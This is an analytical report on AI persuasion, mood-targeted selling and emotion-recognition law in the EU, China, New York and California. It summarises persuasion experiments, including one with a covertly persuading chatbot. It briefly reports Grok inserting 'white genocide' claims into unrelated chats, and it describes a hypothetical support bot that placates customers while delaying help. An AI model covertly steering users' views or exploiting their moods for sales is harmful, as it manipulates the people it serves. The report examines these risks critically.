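Worries about mood-based persuasion rest on three claims: that AI can persuade people, that tailoring a message to a person makes it more persuasive, and that tailoring it to the person's inferred mood makes it more persuasive still. The evidence for the first claim is strong.

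*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Compared with people who had chatted about a neutral topic, AI moved opinions by about 13 points, ordinary people recruited online by 4.7, professional fundraisers by 6.9, and elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues in advance, by 8.3.

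In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

AI's advantage came mainly from the amount of information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. So AI does not need to know how people feel to persuade them.

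Among the people the researchers surveyed again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation meant to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in ordinary use. They built their own chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

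Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In terms of support for a $1,500 monthly payment, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The covert effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the users in the covert group had seen the policy mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, and the share reached 60% by the end. If all of the effect came from those users, it averaged about 0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations per user. That is only a sixth of the effect of one open conversation, so brief asides also seem to persuade weakly.

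This is more reassuring about politics than about sales. A chatbot has to wait for a chance to mention basic income, but someone who asks a shopping assistant for a flight has already raised the subject the seller wants to discuss.

### Tailoring to a person, and to a mood

The evidence for the second claim is thinner and mixed. Velez and colleagues describe a study by Tappin and colleagues in which randomly chosen messages about basic income worked, as did messages the researchers had optimised. Views on an immigration policy shifted clearly only when the researchers matched messages to the recipients. Tailoring seems to help on some issues and add little on others, perhaps because people have more settled views about immigration. A chatbot also does some tailoring in every conversation by answering the user's objections, so the question for a company is how much a stored profile adds.

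There is little direct evidence for the third claim, that matching a pitch to an inferred mood makes it more persuasive. The persuaders in the experiments by Hackenburg and by Velez had no mood detector, and Hackenburg and colleagues used only text. The large effects in those studies are evidence about arguments, not about mood.

A proper test would need at least three groups. One would get a pitch matched to the mood the software inferred, another a pitch matched to a mood picked at random, and the third a standard pitch. Without the random group, researchers could not tell whether the matching helped or whether emotional pitches simply sell better than standard ones. A fourth group, with pitches matched to the mood people reported, would show how much the software's mistakes reduce the pitch's effect.

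### Why a weak guess can still pay

A persuader doesn't need to be right about any particular person. If a matched pitch raises the chance of a sale by g, a mismatched one lowers it by l, and the software guesses correctly with probability p, the average gain per person is

gain = (p × g) − ((1 − p) × l)

Suppose a company sends its pitch to a million people, and g and l are both 2 percentage points, effects invented for illustration. The table uses rates from earlier sections for guessing whether someone's own rating of a feeling is above or below average.

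| What the guess is based on | Correct guesses | Extra sales | People who get the wrong pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartwatch stress score | 51% | 400 | 490,000 |
| Smartwatch "body battery", for tiredness | 53% | 1,200 | 470,000 |
| Transcript of speech, for how pleasant the person feels | 60% | 4,000 | 400,000 |

If each sale earned $25 and each guess cost one cent, using the watch's stress score would break even and using the transcript would earn the company $90,000. A detector that is wrong about 400,000 people would be useless in a clinic, but it would make a profit here. The company wouldn't need to know which guesses were wrong, because it only looks at total sales.

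A wrong pitch harms the person who receives it. Someone who is grieving may get a cheerful offer to upgrade, and someone worried about money may get a countdown clock. Each harm is small, and the person has no reason to suspect that a guess caused it, so few will complain. An assistant that adapts its care for the user's benefit has to consider these harms. A seller's only financial reasons to do so are legal limits on manipulation and the risk of losing customers.

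More accurate software would not remove the conflict of interest. A seller that correctly detects exhaustion could save its most expensive offer for when the user is too tired to compare prices. Perfect accuracy would increase the company's gain and might also increase the user's loss.

A seller doesn't need accurate emotion labels. A company can train software directly on sales, and if a flat voice at ten in the evening predicts that someone will buy, it can use that pattern whether or not the speaker is sad. The lack of good ground truth about emotions limits every detector meant for care, but not software meant to persuade, which can use sales figures as its labels.

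Users may not be able to protect themselves by paying attention. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, whether people felt a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot that behaves this openly risks detection and may lose users. A change of tone or timing is much harder to notice than an irrelevant political claim.

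### Patents and products

Companies are clearly interested in inferring moods, but a patent shows only that a company thought an idea was worth protecting. Patent examiners check whether an invention is new, not how often it infers a mood correctly.

*Meta patented a wearable that listens all day to guess your feelings* (Toohey, July 2026) describes a Meta patent for a device that would record its wearer throughout the day and infer feelings from sounds such as sighs and laughter. The technology writer Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *Meta запатентовала ИИ, который будет постоянно анализировать голос и окружение* that the software would combine the sound with the time, the wearer's location and their online activity. The main use in the patent is fitness coaching, with workouts that adapt to the wearer's emotional state. Meta has not announced a product, and the patent is not evidence that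 the company targets advertising by mood, though it describes most of the data such targeting would need.

Amazon's Halo fitness band, released in 2020, had a microphone and a feature that analysed the wearer's tone of voice. Darth Sahara reports that Amazon removed the microphone from the next version after users criticised it, and closed the whole Halo line in 2023. Customers could object because they knew about the microphone, but they would find it harder to object to an assistant that already listens for other reasons and starts using their tone of voice as well.

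A company's interests and a customer's can also diverge in customer service. Markus Brinsa, who writes the site Chatbots Behaving Badly, gives the hypothetical example of a support chatbot that keeps an upset customer calm for twenty minutes. This would count as a success in the company's statistics even if the chatbot had only delayed the help the customer needed. To tell the difference, the company would have to record whether it had solved the problem as well as how the customer sounded at the end.

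## Laws that restrict emotion recognition and laws that require it

In the European Union, a company may use software to judge from a caller's voice whether the caller is upset, but it may not use the same software on the employee who answers. By contrast, China and some US states require companies that run companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, to respond when a user seems to be in danger, so the companies need some way to detect it.

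### What the EU counts as emotion recognition

Bird & Bird's *What is an Emotion Recognition System under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that Article 3(39) of the Act defines these systems as ones whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data is personal data that comes from technically processing someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, which can include their face, voice or pulse. The definition excludes software that works only from what people write.

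The Act's preamble, in a passage that the data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, narrows the definition further. Pain and tiredness count as physical states, so software that monitors a pilot for fatigue is not emotion recognition. Detecting a frown, a smile or a raised voice is not emotion recognition either, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. This leaves a loophole, because software could list the employees who raised their voices that day and let a manager conclude that they were angry.

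The passage gives eleven examples of emotions and intentions, including happiness, anger and shame, but not fear, stress or depression. The list is open-ended, so fear almost certainly counts, but a smartwatch's stress score is harder to classify. The score resembles tiredness if it measures bodily arousal, as Siepe and colleagues suggest, and an emotion if it is meant to show that the wearer is worried.

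General voice assistants are another hard case because the definition depends on purpose. GPT Realtime 2 takes in tone of voice along with the words, but OpenAI could argue that its purpose is conversation. A bank that instructs the same model to listen for fear before approving a transfer has probably given it the purpose of inferring emotions.

### The ban at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, bans selling or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not mention biometric data, but the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret it as covering only inferences from such data. These guidelines are not binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited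 practices*.

In the EU Commission guidelines' examples, whether the ban on emotion recognition applies depends mostly on whose emotions the software reads, and where. According to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), a call centre may not use webcams and voice recognition to track whether its staff are angry, and employers may not infer emotions from typing, facial expressions or posture. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* lists uses outside the ban, including a call centre that tracks its customers' emotions by voice and an online language course that uses emotion detection.

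A company that uses emotion recognition on its callers must exclude its staff from the analysis, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. In practice, it has to separate the two voices on each call, and it could break the law if that step regularly failed. Breaching the EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

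### Weak science and unequal power

*Recital 44* of the Act explains the ban by citing "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition. It lists the main shortcomings as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. These match three of the four criteria that Barrett and colleagues applied to faces in 2019, in the same order, so the drafters probably drew on that review or on work influenced by it.

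They left out the fourth criterion, validity. This may be the most serious omission for voices, because a speech model could meet the other three criteria by matching listeners' judgments everywhere and still often be wrong about what speakers feel.

*Recital 44* also cites the imbalance of power between employers and staff and between schools and pupils. That helps explain why the ban covers only workplaces and schools. Weak science alone cannot explain this limit, since software that misreads a cashier's face will misread a shopper's too. A shopper who objects to the camera can go elsewhere, but an employee who objects may lose their job.

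Some commentators worry that a ban based on inaccuracy would lose its justification once the software improved. *Teaching without emotions* describes this criticism and defends the ban by arguing that inferring pupils' inner states is intrusive in itself. That seems the better argument, because a detector that correctly reported every moment of boredom would give a manager more power over staff than one that was wrong half the time.

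### What applies in December 2026

The table sets out the main rules in the EU, China and the two US states discussed below.

| Rule | Where it applies | What it requires | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban | Inferring emotions from biometric data at work or in education | Not doing it, except for medical or safety reasons | February 2025 |
| EU duty to inform | Permitted emotion recognition | Telling people by their first exposure to it | August 2026 |
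| EU high-risk duties | Permitted emotion recognition | Accuracy, good data, human oversight | December 2027 |
| China's Interim Measures | Companion services for the public | Identifying risks, calming users, contacting someone in a crisis | July 2026 |
| New York and California laws | Companion chatbots | Referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services | Both already in force |

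The Act's high-risk duties matter most for accuracy because Article 15 requires makers of high-risk systems to declare how accurate their systems are. The list of high-risk systems in Annex III, which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces, includes those intended for emotion recognition. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives late technical standards as one reason. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that a grace period will cover some systems already on the market.

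The duty to inform people started on time. Under the European Commission's *Article 50*, an organisation that uses emotion recognition must clearly tell the people exposed to it, no later than their first exposure. The duty also covers recordings that a company analyses later. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says the notice does not have to explain what the system is for. A caller may therefore learn that software is analysing their emotions, but not whether the company will use the results to bring in a supervisor or to time a sales offer. Until December 2027, the AI Act does not require the company to show that the software works.

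National authorities enforce most of these rules. Fines for failing to inform people can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission's AI Office is responsible when one company supplies both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on, as OpenAI and Google do with their voice assistants.

Companies also have to follow older laws. Italy's data protection authority fined the companion app Replika €5 million, according to lawyers at the Beijing firm Han Kun (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*). The fine was for how the app handled personal data, not for misreading emotions. The same lawyers report that some members of the European Parliament want to list AI companions as high-risk. In its *Public Consultation of the European Commission on High-Risk AI Systems* (2025), Germany's federation of consumer organisations, the Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband,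 asked for the same listing for chatbots that infer emotions from biometric data.

### China's rules before and after consultation

China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services on 27 December 2025. Huanqiu's *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025) reprints the full draft. Article 11 required companies to be able to recognise a user's state, and to assess users' emotions and how dependent they had become, while protecting their privacy. Companies had to intervene if a user showed extreme emotions or addiction. If a user explicitly spoke of attempting suicide or self-harm, a person had to take over the conversation, and the company had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. William Fry's *China's draft framework for emotionally interactive AI* describes the takeover rule as a required capability, not a best-efforts obligation.

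Five government agencies issued the final version, the Interim Measures, on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. It no longer requires companies to assess users' emotions or to have a person take over, according to City-Yuwa's complete Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

Article 13 now requires companies to identify risks to users' safety promptly. When a company finds that a user is in an extreme emotional state, its service must generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help. When a user clearly shows that their life is in danger, such as by attempting suicide, or when they face or have just suffered a major financial loss, the company must step in and contact their guardian or emergency contact.

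Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* calls the remaining duty "mandatory emotional distress detection", while 段 and colleagues see a minimum responsibility to identify risks and respond. The second description fits the text better. A company that never looked for risks would breach Article 13, but it no longer has to judge every user's mood. The Measures do not specify whether companies should look for danger in words, voices or faces, or how often the software may be wrong. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that an official at a Chinese standards institute has called for standards to support the Measures.

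The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had warned that the draft's impact would depend on whether it covered only companions or nearly all chatbots. The agencies also narrowed the final rules to services that offer sustained emotional interaction, excluding customer service, work assistants and educational tools that do not. A Chinese bank's telephone assistant is therefore probably exempt, even though a frightened customer authorising a transfer may be about to suffer a major financial loss.

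Article 8 prohibits companion services from using emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. The ban could restrict sales pitches matched to a user's mood, whether or not the software inferred the mood correctly.

Fines under China's rules range from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan, or about $1,500 to $30,000, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The maximum fine under the EU's ban is more than a thousand times larger. But Chinese authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service, which is a much bigger threat than the fines. Caixin Global's *China’s First AI Companion Rules to Curb Addiction, Protect Minors* (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance disabled persona features in their chatbots because of the rules.

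### Companion chatbots in New York and California

New York's law on companion chatbots is already in force. California's (SB 243) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including referral to a crisis service such as a hotline. Duball reports that various other US states have passed laws on disclosure and user safety.

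In both states, the duty depends on what the user expresses. Neither law requires a company to analyse tone of voice, facial expressions or heart rate. A user who writes "I want to die" is clearly covered, but one who sobs and says everything is fine probably is not.

*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares these laws with the Chinese draft. In this account, the American laws let people decide how close they get to a chatbot and intervene only to prevent extremes such as suicide. The Chinese draft treats users as vulnerable and also tries to protect their other relationships. This explains why the Chinese rules also cover dependence, which is much harder to define than a statement about suicide. Under the final Measures, a companion service must show a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, and it can meet this part of the duty just by timing use.

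As signed, California's law also requires companies to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many crisis referrals they have made. These reports could add to the scarce public data, but like OpenAI's count of police referrals, they will not show how often the software was right.

### Whether the European ban blocks useful care

The best argument against the ban is that some people will not tell their employer or university that they are struggling, and software that detected a change in their voice might lead someone to offer help. A European university that wanted to screen students' voices for suicidal thoughts, as Lyu and colleagues did in China, would have to rely on the medical exception.

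The exception to the EU's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces covers systems sold strictly for medical or safety reasons, such as therapy. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* suggests it could also let employers monitor staff for stress or burnout in factories and on building sites. This reading seems generous, because almost any monitoring of staff could be described as concern for their wellbeing. General wellbeing software from an employer is probably the kind of care the ban affects most.

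On present evidence, the restrictions on emotion recognition prevent little benefit, since the studies of sensor-based support found no clear improvement in wellbeing. Doctors can still use voice software with patients, and anyone can use it at home. Employers can also ask staff how they are.

A more serious criticism is that the ban depends on the type of signal and the setting, although the harm depends mostly on what is done in response. A system that detected strain in an employee's voice and privately suggested a break would probably be illegal. Software like Gaggle, which scans pupils' writing, would fall outside the ban even if its alerts led police to visit a child's home. Other European laws, especially on data protection, might still prevent this.

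The duty to inform people could also make it harder to protect them. If a bank announces that its software listens for fear, a person forcing the customer to pay will hear the announcement too. Article 50 makes an exception for systems that the law permits for detecting or preventing crime, which might cover a fraud check. It would be less likely to cover a companion app that listens for signs of abuse at home.

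### Whether a duty to detect demands too much accuracy

Whether software is accurate enough to meet a duty to detect depends on the signal it uses and the response the law requires. The table applies error rates from earlier sections to a hypothetical Chinese companion service with 100,000 monthly users, the size at which it must submit a safety assessment. In this example, 0.15% of users, or 150 people, are at risk of suicide, and the software judges each user once.

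| Detector | People at risk it finds | People it wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|
| Voice systems in the June 2026 test, with the strongest instructions | 112 | About 20,000 |
| Verily's text filter, on messages about suicide and self-harm | 147 | About 14,000 |
| Verily's text filter, on its easier set of messages | 149 | About 800 |

These figures are rough. The voice systems were meant to detect fear in a bank customer, and Verily tested its filter on collections of messages, not on companion chats. Still, no company could reasonably telephone 20,000 families, or even 800, to reach about 150 people. Sending the same users calming messages would do much less harm than calling their families.

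The final Chinese rules fit these limits fairly well, because they require only a calming response to extreme emotion and reserve outside contact for danger that the user has clearly shown. The draft also reserved outside contact for explicit statements, but it required an assessment of everyone's emotions, which current software cannot make reliably. However, the final rules dropped the requirement for a person to take over, which made them worse because a company can now contact a parent without anyone having read the conversation. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature has human reviewers check each case before contacting anyone.

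The penalties also favour raising the alarm, because the heaviest Chinese fine applies when a violation harms someone's life or health, and the Measures set no matching penalty for alarming a family needlessly. The rules also make no exception for when the emergency contact is the person the user fears.

The American duty requires less accuracy. Software can recognise many explicit statements in text, and a wrong referral only shows the user a hotline number. New York requires reasonable efforts, so a company does not break the law every time it misses a user who needs a referral. But the duty does little for people who hide what they feel or use private codes.

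A company selling the same voice companion in Europe and China could satisfy both sets of rules most cheaply by analysing only transcripts. The product would then probably fall outside the EU's definition of emotion recognition and could still respond in China to users who said they were in danger, but it could not detect that a user was crying.
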